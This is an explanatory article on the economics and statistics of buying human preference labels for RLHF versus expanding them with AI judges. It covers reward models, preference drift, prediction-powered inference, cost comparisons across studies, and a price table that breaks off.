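# Buying new human preference labels or expanding old ones with AI

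## What is being bought: human labels, synthetic labels and their ageing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices and adjust the model to fit them. Each recorded choice is a preference label, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a judge's verdict on which is better. The judge may be a person or another AI system, and people cost far more. A developer who already has human labels can therefore buy more or turn to synthetic expansion, which uses AI to grow the existing labels into a larger training set.

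Early RLHF on language models relied on human comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model compared responses against a list of written principles. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts it as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024; first circulated in 2023) trained reward models on AI labels alone and compared the results with human feedback. Mixtures of human and synthetic data have since become common. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs, some from public human-annotated sets and some generated.

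### From a choice to a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties, though developers commonly reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training. The developer usually contracts a vendor to supply the annotators and writes detailed instructions covering priorities and corner cases. Labels arrive in weekly batches, the first of which serve mostly for calibration. Each label records only which response the annotator preferred, and both may have been wrong.

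A reward model turns these verdicts into scores. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

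Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent, of being chosen. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty over many labels. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, because only the difference counts.

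Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Its loss keeps the Bradley-Terry form, but the score of a response is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy.

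AI labels come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues gave their judge a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and the two responses, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected the result, especially with smaller judges, so the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

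As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic labels as the reverse. Adding more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, which is a systematic error in the source. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) polled their LLM judge 32 times on each pair, and on average about 92 percent of the votes on helpfulness and 88 percent on summarization matched the majority. Two people who labelled a separate set of 50 comparisons per task agreed with each other on only 80 percent for helpfulness and 60 percent for summarization. The judge's consistency doesn't prove its accuracy, as the paper notes, since a judge that always favoured the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

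### Making old labels go further

The most direct form of expansion is to train a reward model on the old labels and use it to label new responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does this with single responses rather than pairs. It uses the scores of winners and losers in the labelled pairs to choose the cut-off that should misclassify the fewest, then counts every unlabelled response above it as a win and every one below it as a loss. A common cut-off requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but Bradley-Terry scores have meaning only as differences between responses to the same prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tries to expand the few comparisons available for each user, addresses this problem by centring scores on the mean of each pair.

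Developers can also have an LLM judge label new pairs, guided by the old labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the largest pipeline of this kind in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. For each unlabelled pair, it retrieves similar pairs that people judged under a strict protocol and adds them to the judge's prompt as examples. Several language models then vote repeatedly, and the pipeline merges their votes so that no single model's bias decides the label.

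Another approach makes new pairs from old responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model rewrite an answer so that one quality, such as factual accuracy, gets better or worse while the rest changes as little as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new pair, labelled according to whether the model was told to improve or worsen the answer. They also match pairs of answers with a question that neither answer addresses and label each pair a tie, which trains the reward model to disregard length and formatting. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) applies similar rewriting to sparse user feedback on medical answers. Its pairs that contained real user behaviour were 92 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for purely synthetic pairs.

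Some new preference pairs can be inferred from existing ones, without any new text. If an annotator preferred A to B and B to C, it is reasonable to infer that they would prefer A to C. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses this inference to expand 337 human-annotated pairs to 414.

Expansion can also include correcting existing labels. Liu and colleagues keep an existing label only if it agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data and also with either the LLM judges or their best current reward model. They discard the other pairs, but have experimented with swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the discarded pairs and returning them to the training data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a more drastic approach, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabels 155,577 human-labelled pairs without changing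 their prompts or responses. This is a borderline case of expansion because it keeps the human prompts but none of the human labels.

All these methods start from seed labels, and it matters whether people or an AI model made them. Lee, Lim and colleagues use UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset whose ratings came from an AI model, as do Srivastava and colleagues. Results on UltraFeedback show how well a method expands AI labels, but are weaker evidence of how well it would expand human ones.

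Synthetic data made from scratch uses no existing human labels, apart from any human judgements that went into training the models. Banerjee and colleagues began with short descriptions of imaginary people, had a language model write what each might ask, generated two replies to each conversation, and had an LLM judge choose between them. Their helpfulness set contained about 105,000 conversations. Many experiments that compare "human" with "synthetic" data test only this kind, so they don't show whether expanding old human labels would work or whether using those labels would have improved the synthetic data.

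### Three ways a label ages

Preference drift occurs when people come to prefer a different response to the same prompt. In 2019, most annotators would have favoured an answer that recommended greeting an interviewer with a firm handshake. By the spring of 2020, many of them would have favoured one that advised against it. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, a changed population of annotators and social influence among the causes. They point out that standard training methods treat such changes as noise and give an outdated label as much weight as a new one.

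In standard drift, people change how good a response must be for them to accept it, but they still rank responses in the same order. A traveller who was grateful for a translation app's stilted but intelligible sentence ten years ago would probably reject it today, while still preferring it to a garbled one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) presents a simple model in which a voter rejects both answers if neither's perceived quality reaches a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the qualities are 6 and 4, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 changes the vote from a win for the first answer to "both are bad", although the voter still considers the first answer better. Standard drift therefore mainly affects absolute labels, such as thumbs-up ratings, because a forced choice between two responses doesn't depend on the threshold. In real votes,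 Chen and colleagues found that acceptance changed while the ranking largely did not.

In response shift, the people stay the same but the responses they judge change. Suppose that last year's model answered requests for a weekend in Rome with a short list of sights, and that annotators tended to prefer the fuller list. This year's model writes a timetable several pages long. The old labels may all still be right, but no annotator has compared two of these timetables. A reward model trained on the short lists will score them anyway, and may keep rewarding length far past the point where a tourist would stop reading. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels of the old kind may not fix this. Even with unlimited comparisons of the old model's responses, the reward model that best fits those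 responses is generally not the one that best fits the new model's.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits when annotators' labels change over time, and further rounds of data collection when the trained model produces unusual outputs.

### What expansion does to an outdated judgement

In an invented example, a developer holds 1,000 labels on the interview question. The handshake is favoured in 90 percent of the 900 older labels but only 20 percent of the 100 recent ones. That makes 830 of the 1,000 labels, so a reward model fitted to all of them will give the handshake a probability of about 83 percent. If the developer then uses this model to label 10,000 new pairs of the same kind by picking the higher score, all 10,000 labels will favour the handshake. The new labels repeat the outdated judgement and leave out the minority preference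 that showed it was out of date.

Of the ways to expand old labels with AI, labelling with a reward model is thus the most exposed to preference drift. Inferring that A beats C because A beat B and B beat C has the same weakness, since one reversed preference among the original labels can spoil every pair derived from it. An LLM judge shown old labels as examples tends to reproduce old preferences less strongly, because it also draws on its own training, which may be more recent. When preferences change, the developer can replace those examples with a small batch of new human labels, and the judge will then apply the newer preferences.

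With rewriting, much depends on which quality the rewrite changes. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the qualities they change have a stable link to the true reward, which is plausible for factual accuracy but much less so for tone. The ties they create from irrelevant questions don't copy any old verdicts.

Correcting labels can fix the problem, provided that the checker is more up to date than the labels it checks. A checker trained mostly on old labels would flag the 80 recent labels against the handshake as mistakes and reverse them. Asking a current LLM judge to choose again avoids this error, but introduces the judge's own label bias and leaves out whatever its training data missed. The same applies to data made from scratch.

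AI labels can help with response shift, because a reward model or an LLM judge can label the new model's responses as soon as they exist, although a reward model is then extrapolating from the texts it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that needs neither new responses nor new labels. They weight each old pair by the joint probability of its two responses under the current model, divided by their joint probability under the old one. If each response has become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The method works best while the two models still write alike. Once they diverge, a few old pairs carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unstable. Reweighting also can't show whether annotators have changed their minds. That information can only come from people judging now, or from an AI system that has learned from them.

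A team with a fixed budget and an existing set of human labels has to decide whether the next dollar would improve the model more if spent on new human judgements or on using AI to expand the old labels.

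## Statistical theory: what one more label is worth

A label is worth buying if the improvement it is expected to make to a later decision is worth more than the label costs. Decision theorists call the worth of this improvement the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed the idea for sampling problems, in which someone must decide how many observations to pay for before acting. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave the example of a builder who could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. The spy's report is worth something only if it might change the builder's bid.

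Suppose a developer must decide whether to replace their current model with a new one. They think there is a 70 percent chance that users will prefer the new model, which would make switching earn $10,000, and a 30 percent chance that users will like it less, which would make switching lose $10,000. Switching now has an expected value of $4,000. If the developer could first learn which model users prefer, they would switch only if it were the new one, and the expected value would rise to $7,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $3,000, and no study of users' preferences can be worth more than that, however many labels it collects.

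Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time raises the expected value to $5,000, so it is worth $1,000. One that is right 65 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the developer would switch to the new model whatever the study found. Even after a bad result, the odds would favour the new model by 0.245 to 0.195. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected net benefit of sampling as the expected gain from a study minus its cost. The buyer has to estimate this before seeing any data, so they need a model of what the data might show.

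Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, used this reasoning to choose which voicemail messages a person should label. Their classifier sorted messages into two classes, such as calls from mobile phones and calls from other phones, and they measured the costs of errors and labels in the same currency. For each unlabelled message, the program updated the classifier as if the message belonged to the first class and added up the expected cost of errors over all messages. It did the same for the second class, then averaged the two totals, weighted by the current probability of each class. The label's value was the fall in expected cost minus the label's price, and the program requested the label with the highest value. Averaged over 20 runs, this method gave significantly lower total costs than choosing messages at random or by how uncertain the classifier was.

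In this scheme, a label is worth more if the classifier will be used more, because each error the label prevents would have recurred more often. Labeling stops when no remaining label is worth its price. But the scheme values labels one at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that it may therefore stop too early, since 200 labels could overturn a decision that ten might not. A later section describes the score that Ding and colleagues use to choose comparisons for people to label.

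With a fixed budget and two sources of labels, the rule is to spend the next dollar on the source with the highest expected improvement per dollar. A human label that helps ten times as much as a synthetic one is still the worse purchase if it costs a hundred times as much. The better source can change as the money is spent, because each new label from a source usually adds less than the one before.

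### A budget model for a win rate

A simple model shows when the better choice switches between human and synthetic labels. Suppose the developer wants to estimate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model's answer. They have n human labels, which are right on average and each have variance s². They also have N synthetic labels, which each have variance t² and share a bias b. If b is 0.05, the synthetic labels misstate the win rate by five percentage points however many there are. The developer knows roughly how large b is but not its sign, because otherwise they could subtract it. The errors in the two sets are independent.

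The average of the human labels has an expected squared error of s²/n. For the synthetic labels the figure is b² + t²/N, in which only the second part shrinks as N grows. If the developer gives the synthetic average a weight w and the human average the rest, the squared error of the combination is

w²(b² + t²/N) + (1 − w)²s²/n

The best w weights each average in inverse proportion to its squared error. The error of the combination is then s²/(n + m), where

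m = s² / (b² + t²/N)

The developer would get the same result from n + m human labels and no synthetic ones, so the synthetic set is worth m human labels. As N grows, m approaches s²/b² but never exceeds it.

A win-or-lose label has a variance of about 0.25 when the two models are evenly matched, so let s² = t² = 0.25. Let a human label cost $1.30 and a synthetic one $0.0102, prices that the next section explains. However large it is, a synthetic set with a bias of five percentage points is worth at most 100 human labels, and one with a bias of one point is worth at most 2,500.

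| Synthetic labels | Cost | Equivalent human labels, b = 0.05 | Equivalent human labels, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.02 | 50 | 96 |
| 1,000 | $10.20 | 91 | 714 |
| 10,000 | $102 | 99 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,020 | 99.9 | 2,439 |

The first synthetic labels are each worth almost as much as a human label, at less than a hundredth of the price. But with the larger bias, increasing the number of synthetic labels from 10,000 to 100,000 costs another $918 and improves accuracy by less than one more human label would.

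To find the point at which the developer should switch, compare what one more label of each kind adds to n + m. A human label adds 1. A synthetic label adds s²t²/(b²N + t²)². Dividing each by its price and setting the results equal gives

N* = (s·t·√(human price / synthetic price) − t²) / b²

The developer should buy synthetic labels until they have N* of them, then spend the rest of the budget on human labels. N* is about 1,030 if the bias is five points and about 25,700 if it is one point.

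With a $1,000 budget and an AI judge that has a five-point bias, the best plan spends about $10 on synthetic labels and $990 on 761 human ones. Together they are worth about 850 human labels, compared with 769 if all the money goes to human labels and 100 if it all goes to synthetic ones. With a one-point bias, the best plan spends about $262 on synthetic labels and is worth about 2,850 human labels. Spending everything on synthetic labels is then worth about 2,440, far more than spending everything on human ones. A developer with only $100 and the judge with a one-point bias should buy only synthetic labels, because $100 doesn't pay for N* of them.

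Cheaper synthetic labels would add little value, because at these prices N* of them already deliver 91 percent of the cap, whatever the bias. If they became a hundred times cheaper, N* would rise to about 11,200 in the five-point case, but the value of the set would rise only from 91 human labels to 99. Halving the bias would quadruple the cap. A developer who has reached N* should therefore look for a less biased judge before a cheaper one.

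The model so far shows how to divide a budget but not how large it should be. *Value of Information*, a paper on research design in Bayesian statistics, suggests asking what the decision-maker would pay for a given reduction in variance. Suppose the developer would pay $520 to reduce the squared error by 0.0001. They should keep buying human labels until n + m reaches 1,000, when one more would add $1.30 worth of accuracy. They should therefore buy about 1,030 synthetic labels and 909 human ones if the bias is five points, or about 11,300 synthetic labels, for $115, and no human ones if it is one point.

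The same formula applies to old human labels. If preferences have shifted by five percentage points since the labels were collected, 1,000 old labels are worth about 91 new ones. A later section models this bias as growing with the age of the labels.

Synthetic expansion needs more care because its errors aren't independent of the seed labels. If a labeller trained on k seed labels simply reproduces their win rate, every synthetic label inherits the seeds' sampling error, which has variance s²/k, as a shared bias. Then b² is at least s²/k, so the expansion can't be worth more than the k labels it came from, and adding it to the seeds would count the same evidence twice. Expansion helps only if the AI contributes something the seeds lack, such as general knowledge of what people like or verdicts on kinds of prompt the seeds missed.

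The model also assumes the size of b is known. To measure it, the developer needs people to judge some of the same comparisons as the AI. If the two agree on 80 percent of them, the difference between their verdicts has a variance of about 0.2. Measuring the bias with a standard error of one percentage point then takes about 2,000 human labels, or $2,600. That is more than the whole budget in the example above, so a developer may have to choose between the plans without being sure how large the bias is.

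Errors that cancel out in a win rate, which is a single number, can still affect a reward model, which has many parameters. For example, a judge might favour long answers to coding questions and short answers to medical ones. If the two errors cancelled, the bias b would be zero for the win rate, but a reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn both. The value of a label for training therefore depends on which part of the model it corrects.

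### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

The budget model allows some bias in exchange for lower variance. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) instead uses human labels to remove the bias. People and the AI judge both label a small random sample, and the judge alone labels a much larger one. The estimate is the judge's average label on the large sample plus the average difference (human label minus judge label) on the small one.

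Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62 percent of 10,000 comparisons. On another 200, the judge prefers it in 61 percent and people prefer it in 55 percent. The judge appears to overstate the win rate by six points, so the corrected estimate is 56 percent. This method requires no assumptions about how the judge works or why it errs. But the small sample must represent the same population as the large one, so a developer can't use last year's human labels to correct this month's comparisons if the responses or preferences have changed.

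The variance of the estimate is

(variance of the judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of the difference between judge and human) / n

With many AI labels, the first part is close to zero, and the second depends on how closely the judge's labels match people's. If the judge and people agree on 80 percent of comparisons in the example, the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. Adding the 10,000 AI labels to the 200 human labels therefore gives about the same precision as 245 human labels.

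*PPI++ (2023)* improves on this by choosing how far to trust the judge. One can write its estimate as

human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

At λ = 0 the developer uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The bracket compares the judge's averages on the small and large samples, which shows whether the small sample happened to favor the new model more or less than the large one. The judge's constant bias cancels out because it affects both averages equally. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, the estimate is 55.6 percent, and the 200 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 305 would alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates directly into the estimate.

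With unlimited AI labels, this kind of correction multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the judge in the example, the factor is about 1.55. In the budget model, synthetic labels instead add a fixed quantity, equivalent to at most 100 human labels for a bias of five points. At best, 20 human labels are therefore worth 120 under the budget model and only 31 under the correction, while 2,000 are worth 2,100 under the budget model and about 3,100 under the correction. The budget model's figure for 20 labels is hard to rely on, however, because 20 shared comparisons measure the judge's bias with a standard error of about ten points.

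### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when scores are binary, no unbiased estimator can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The proof covers methods that draw their human-labelled examples at random and ignore the content of the prompts, so all such methods have the same ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²).

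Their main theorem limits how much AI marks can help in evaluating new models. Suppose a model answers a benchmark, and a cheaper judge marks each answer right or wrong. If the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most one half. Even millions of AI marks can then at best double the effective number of true marks. This is because a good model makes few errors. A judge that makes at least as many will often mark a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so its marks are a poor guide to which of the model's answers are wrong.

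High agreement between a judge and the truth is poor evidence that the judge will save money. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and a judge passes a random 90 percent of its answers, the judge's marks match the truth 82 percent of the time and give the correct average. They are still useless, because they are uncorrelated with which answers are right.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the theorem allows a factor of four instead of two. Dorner and colleagues also point out that a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge, or may want to evaluate a weaker model. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities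 instead of yes-or-no marks helped a little. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B exceeded a factor of two when judging a model five percentage points less accurate than itself, but not when judging models near or above its own level. At the frontier, dividing the prompts into groups and correcting each group separately rarely gained more than a factor of two over sampling human labels from the same groups.

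The main theorem's condition fails for preference comparisons. A model's "score" is now its win rate, which is near 50 percent when two models are evenly matched, while a decent judge agrees with people far more often than that. The ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds. For evenly matched models and a judge that errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 80 percent therefore gives a ceiling of about 1.56, and a ceiling above two requires agreement on more than 85 percent of comparisons. This fits Dorner and colleagues' results on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert verdicts, where the possible gains from GPT-4's verdicts were below two for all six models, though close to two for some.

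Disagreement among people lowers the ceiling further. Suppose two people agree on a share A of comparisons between evenly matched models. Even the best possible judge can't have a squared correlation above 2A − 1 with one person's verdicts, because part of each verdict is particular to that person. The agreement rates from *Human or Synthetic?*, 80 percent for helpfulness and 60 percent for summarization, would limit the gain to factors of 2.5 and 1.25. Those rates come from a small sample, but AI labels can do less to reduce the number of human labels that a corrected estimate needs on tasks where people disagree more.

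The correction also has to start again with each new model, because a judge's bias depends on what it is judging. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with yes-or-no questions, in which several models are right wherever the judge is right and so disagree with it only where it is wrong. Better models therefore disagree with the judge more often, and it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. In a more realistic test, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79 percent of MMLU questions, and it ranked the ten best models badly out of order. After a response shift, human labels collected to measure the judge's bias on the old model's answers may not help estimate its bias on the new model's.

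All of this concerns evaluation, where the aim is an unbiased estimate of one number. Training doesn't have that aim, so a biased synthetic set might still teach a reward model to recognise a clear answer, and might be worth far more than twice the human labels for that purpose. It might also do harm, if training a language model against the reward model pushes the language model towards whatever the judge overrates. Only training experiments, not the theorem, can show whether either happens.

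### Dividing the money between truth and quick comparisons

Human judgements also vary in how thorough they are. A moderator can glance at two AI risk ratings for a post and say which looks closer, or spend an hour finding out how risky the post really is. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask how to divide a budget between these two kinds of judgement. They assume every item already has two free AI estimates. A quick comparison, which they call a preference, costs 1 and shows which estimate is closer to the truth. A ground-truth label costs more and also shows which estimate is closer. These preferences are narrower than preference labels because they concern which estimate is more accurate, not which response people like.

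Preference-Calibrated Active Learning starts with a small batch of fully labelled items. It uses these to estimate, for each kind of item, how much a comparison or a true label would reduce the variance of the final estimate. It then sets the probability of buying each type of judgement to minimise that variance within the budget, and draws the purchases at random. The final estimate gives more weight to true labels from items that were unlikely to receive one, so that the selection doesn't distort the result. With enough data, the method does at least about as well as spending the whole budget on true labels for randomly chosen items.

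Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons can't entirely replace true labels. If a true label carries any relevant information that the comparison lacks, the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels falls to zero. For example, if we know only that a rating of 3 is nearer the truth than a rating of 8, the truth could still be 1 or 5, and a thousand more such comparisons wouldn't show which.

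They also give a condition under which the best plan must include comparisons when the developer doesn't tailor purchases to individual items. Suppose the AI estimates alone account for 40 percent of the variation that matters for the final estimate, adding a comparison raises this to 60 percent, and a true label accounts for all of it. The true label then adds 60 percentage points and the comparison adds 20. If a true label costs more than three times as much as a comparison, the developer should buy some comparisons, because they add more information per dollar.

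To test the method, Dong and colleagues estimated how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness, using 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the free estimates. Over 100 repetitions, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than either of two plans that bought only true labels, one of which also used the AI estimates, as in prediction-powered inference. Its intervals still contained the right answer about 90 percent of the time, as intended. However, the team computed the comparisons from the human scores instead of asking people to make them, so each one correctly identified the nearer estimate. People making quick comparisons would get some wrong, so real comparisons would be less informative.

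### When comparisons can't reveal a judge's bias

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an LLM judge's bias can't be estimated from its own verdicts alone. If a judge seems to favor long answers, for example, a developer can't avoid paying for human labels by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, estimating it along with the quality of each answer, and subtracting it.

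Suppose a judge chooses a long answer over a short one 73 percent of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a difference of one point. The long answer may be one point better and the judge indifferent to length, or the two may be equally good and the judge may award a point for length. The model gives the same 73 percent in both cases. Comparing more answers doesn't help, because adding a point to the quality of every long answer and subtracting a point from the judge's preference for length leaves every predicted verdict the same. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that changing the length term left the model's fit unchanged to four decimal places. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference either.

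Bias towards the first or second position is easier to find because the developer can show the judge the same pair in both orders, which changes position while keeping quality fixed.

Software meant to remove length bias assumes that quality and length are unrelated, which is sometimes true. Xu and colleagues lengthened answers with a clause that added no content and asked 15 judges to compare them. For five cheap judges, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the best five answers that the ranking recovered. Most of the stronger judges already recovered all five, though the team tested some of them on only one to three sets. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, the same correction reduced recovery from 52 to 43 percent, because people also gave higher scores to longer summaries and the judge's preference for length partly matched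 theirs.

One remedy is to write a short and a long version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Because quality is the same in both, the verdict directly measures how length affects the judge. In the experiment, 40 such pairs were enough to estimate the length term without any assumption about how quality and length are related. This method requires only AI calls, but it doesn't measure how length affects people's preferences. The extra words in the experiment were empty by design, whereas a longer real answer may be more helpful, and only people can determine whether the judge overvalues it.

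The other remedy uses a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger judge. The developer fits the model with and without the correction, and turns the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues made 6,000 such decisions at each of several sample sizes. With five trusted labels, the test wrongly turned on the correction twice. With ten or more it never did, but the decisions came from 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The test often missed helpful corrections. Even with 40 trusted labels, it turned on the correction in only 59 percent of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

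Forty human labels would cost $52 at the price used earlier. They would be far too few to measure a five-point bias in a win rate, because the standard error would be about seven points if the judge and people agreed 80 percent of the time. The test can still work with forty labels because it only chooses between two rankings, and it leaves the correction off when the labels don't support it.

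## What a label costs

The budget model in the previous section used prices from Banerjee and colleagues, $1.30 for a human label and $0.0102 for a synthetic one. Other researchers have published very different prices. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people about 8 cents for each German TikTok comment they checked for hostility to immigrants, while GPT-5.2 did the same job for about a tenth of a cent. In an older paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues put the cost of comparing two summaries at $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for GPT-4. *HRLAIF*, a 2024 study by Li, Xiao and colleagues from the Chinese company Tencent, reported a cost of ¥6.3 for people to compare a pair of responses.

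| Source | Year | Task | Who labelled | Price per label | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Compare summaries | People | $0.67 | List price for reading 304 words |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Compare summaries | GPT-4 | $0.06 | List price for two judgements |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Compare responses | Three people | ¥6.3 (about $0.88) | All three judgements |
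| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Compare responses | GPT-3.5 | ¥0.009 (about $0.001) | API fees |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Compare responses or summaries | Crowdworkers | $1.30 | Wages only, based on 2022 spending |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Compare responses | Qwen-3-32B | $0.0102 | Writing the pair and 32 votes |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Compare summaries | Qwen-3-32B | $0.0194 | Writing the pair and 32 votes |
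| Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | Classify a comment | Crowdworkers | $0.083 | Wages, platform fee, qualification test, pilot |
| Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | Classify a comment | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | API fees |

The TikTok prices are for classification rather than preference labels. Annotators read one comment, typically 13 words long, and answered two yes-or-no questions about it, which takes less time than comparing two chatbot answers.

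The GPT-3.5 price is an average. Li and colleagues collected nine responses to each prompt, which makes 36 pairs, and GPT-3.5 labelled all 36 for ¥0.32. At ¥6.3 a pair, human labels would cost about ¥227 per prompt, but the paper gives about ¥150.

### Where the human prices come from

Banerjee and colleagues trained on existing human datasets and estimated what it would cost to collect similar ones today. Their estimate starts from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, for which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to provoke AI assistants into giving harmful answers. Banerjee and colleagues divided the crowdworkers' pay, at least $60,000, by the number of conversations. This gives about $1.55 per conversation with the 39,000 in the paper and about $1.30 with the roughly 45,000 in the public release. The published pay rates are slightly higher. Most crowdworkers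 earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation.

But $1.30 is the price of a whole conversation, which takes more work than a single preference label. The crowdworker had to think of a way to provoke the assistant, write the messages, and choose the more harmful of two replies after each turn. Most conversations had between one and four turns. At $1.30, a four-turn conversation produced four comparisons at about 33 cents each. The $1.30 is therefore a reasonable price for a new conversation with labels, but probably too high for a quick comparison of two existing answers. The price also isn't adjusted for length. The average example in HelpSteer3, one of the human datasets in the experiments, is about three times as long as the average example in the summarization dataset, yet both are priced at $1.30.

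Lee and colleagues accounted for length by pricing labels by the word. In 2023 Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents per unit. A Reddit post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so a label would cost $0.67. The team didn't pay this list price, because its human labels came from existing datasets.

The TikTok study gives the most detailed breakdown of costs. Six annotators worked a total of 26 hours at £9 an hour, and the recruitment platform, Prolific, charged a fee of £77.92. The total was $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. However, to create a reliable test set, Hakimi and colleagues had all six annotators label 250 of the comments and three annotators label another 950. That makes 8,150 separate judgements, at about 5 cents each. The paper's comparison with AI uses a cost of $316 for the 3,800 training labels,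 but these were all single judgements, so they cost about $194 at this rate.

Most of the gap between 5 cents and $1.30 comes from differences in time spent, not wages. The TikTok annotators earned about $12 an hour and spent under 12 seconds on each judgement. The crowdworkers in the red-teaming study could earn at least $15 an hour, but a conversation could take them six minutes.

Experts usually earn more per hour and may take longer. None of these studies gives a separate price for expert labels, and Lee and colleagues say their estimate omits expert pay. Suppose a doctor charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare two answers about drug interactions, so each label costs $25 before fees. With $1,000 and an AI judge that has a five-point bias, the best mix under the budget model would be about 38 labels from the doctor and 4,850 synthetic ones. The synthetic set would be worth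 about 98 of the doctor's labels, far more than the developer could afford. But an AI judge may be more biased on specialist questions, and with a ten-point bias no synthetic set would be worth more than 25 of the doctor's labels.

### Why AI labels cost what they do

Judging accounted for nearly all the cost of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data. For the helpfulness set, a small Llama model wrote the conversations and both replies for $15.56. Qwen-3-32B then judged each of the 105,882 pairs 32 times, for $1,052.67. The team discarded ties, which left 105,128 pairs at a total cost of $0.0102 each. They calculated these costs from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and the July 2026 prices of Groq, a company that sells access to AI models. Groq didn't offer the exact model that wrote the conversations, so the team used its price for a Llama model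 of the same size.

Fewer votes would have made the labels much cheaper. The prices below are calculated as if every vote cost the same, without accounting for the extra ties that a small, even number of votes would produce.

| Votes per pair | Price per helpfulness label | Price per summarization label | Helpfulness labels for $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0005 | $0.0007 | 2,800 |
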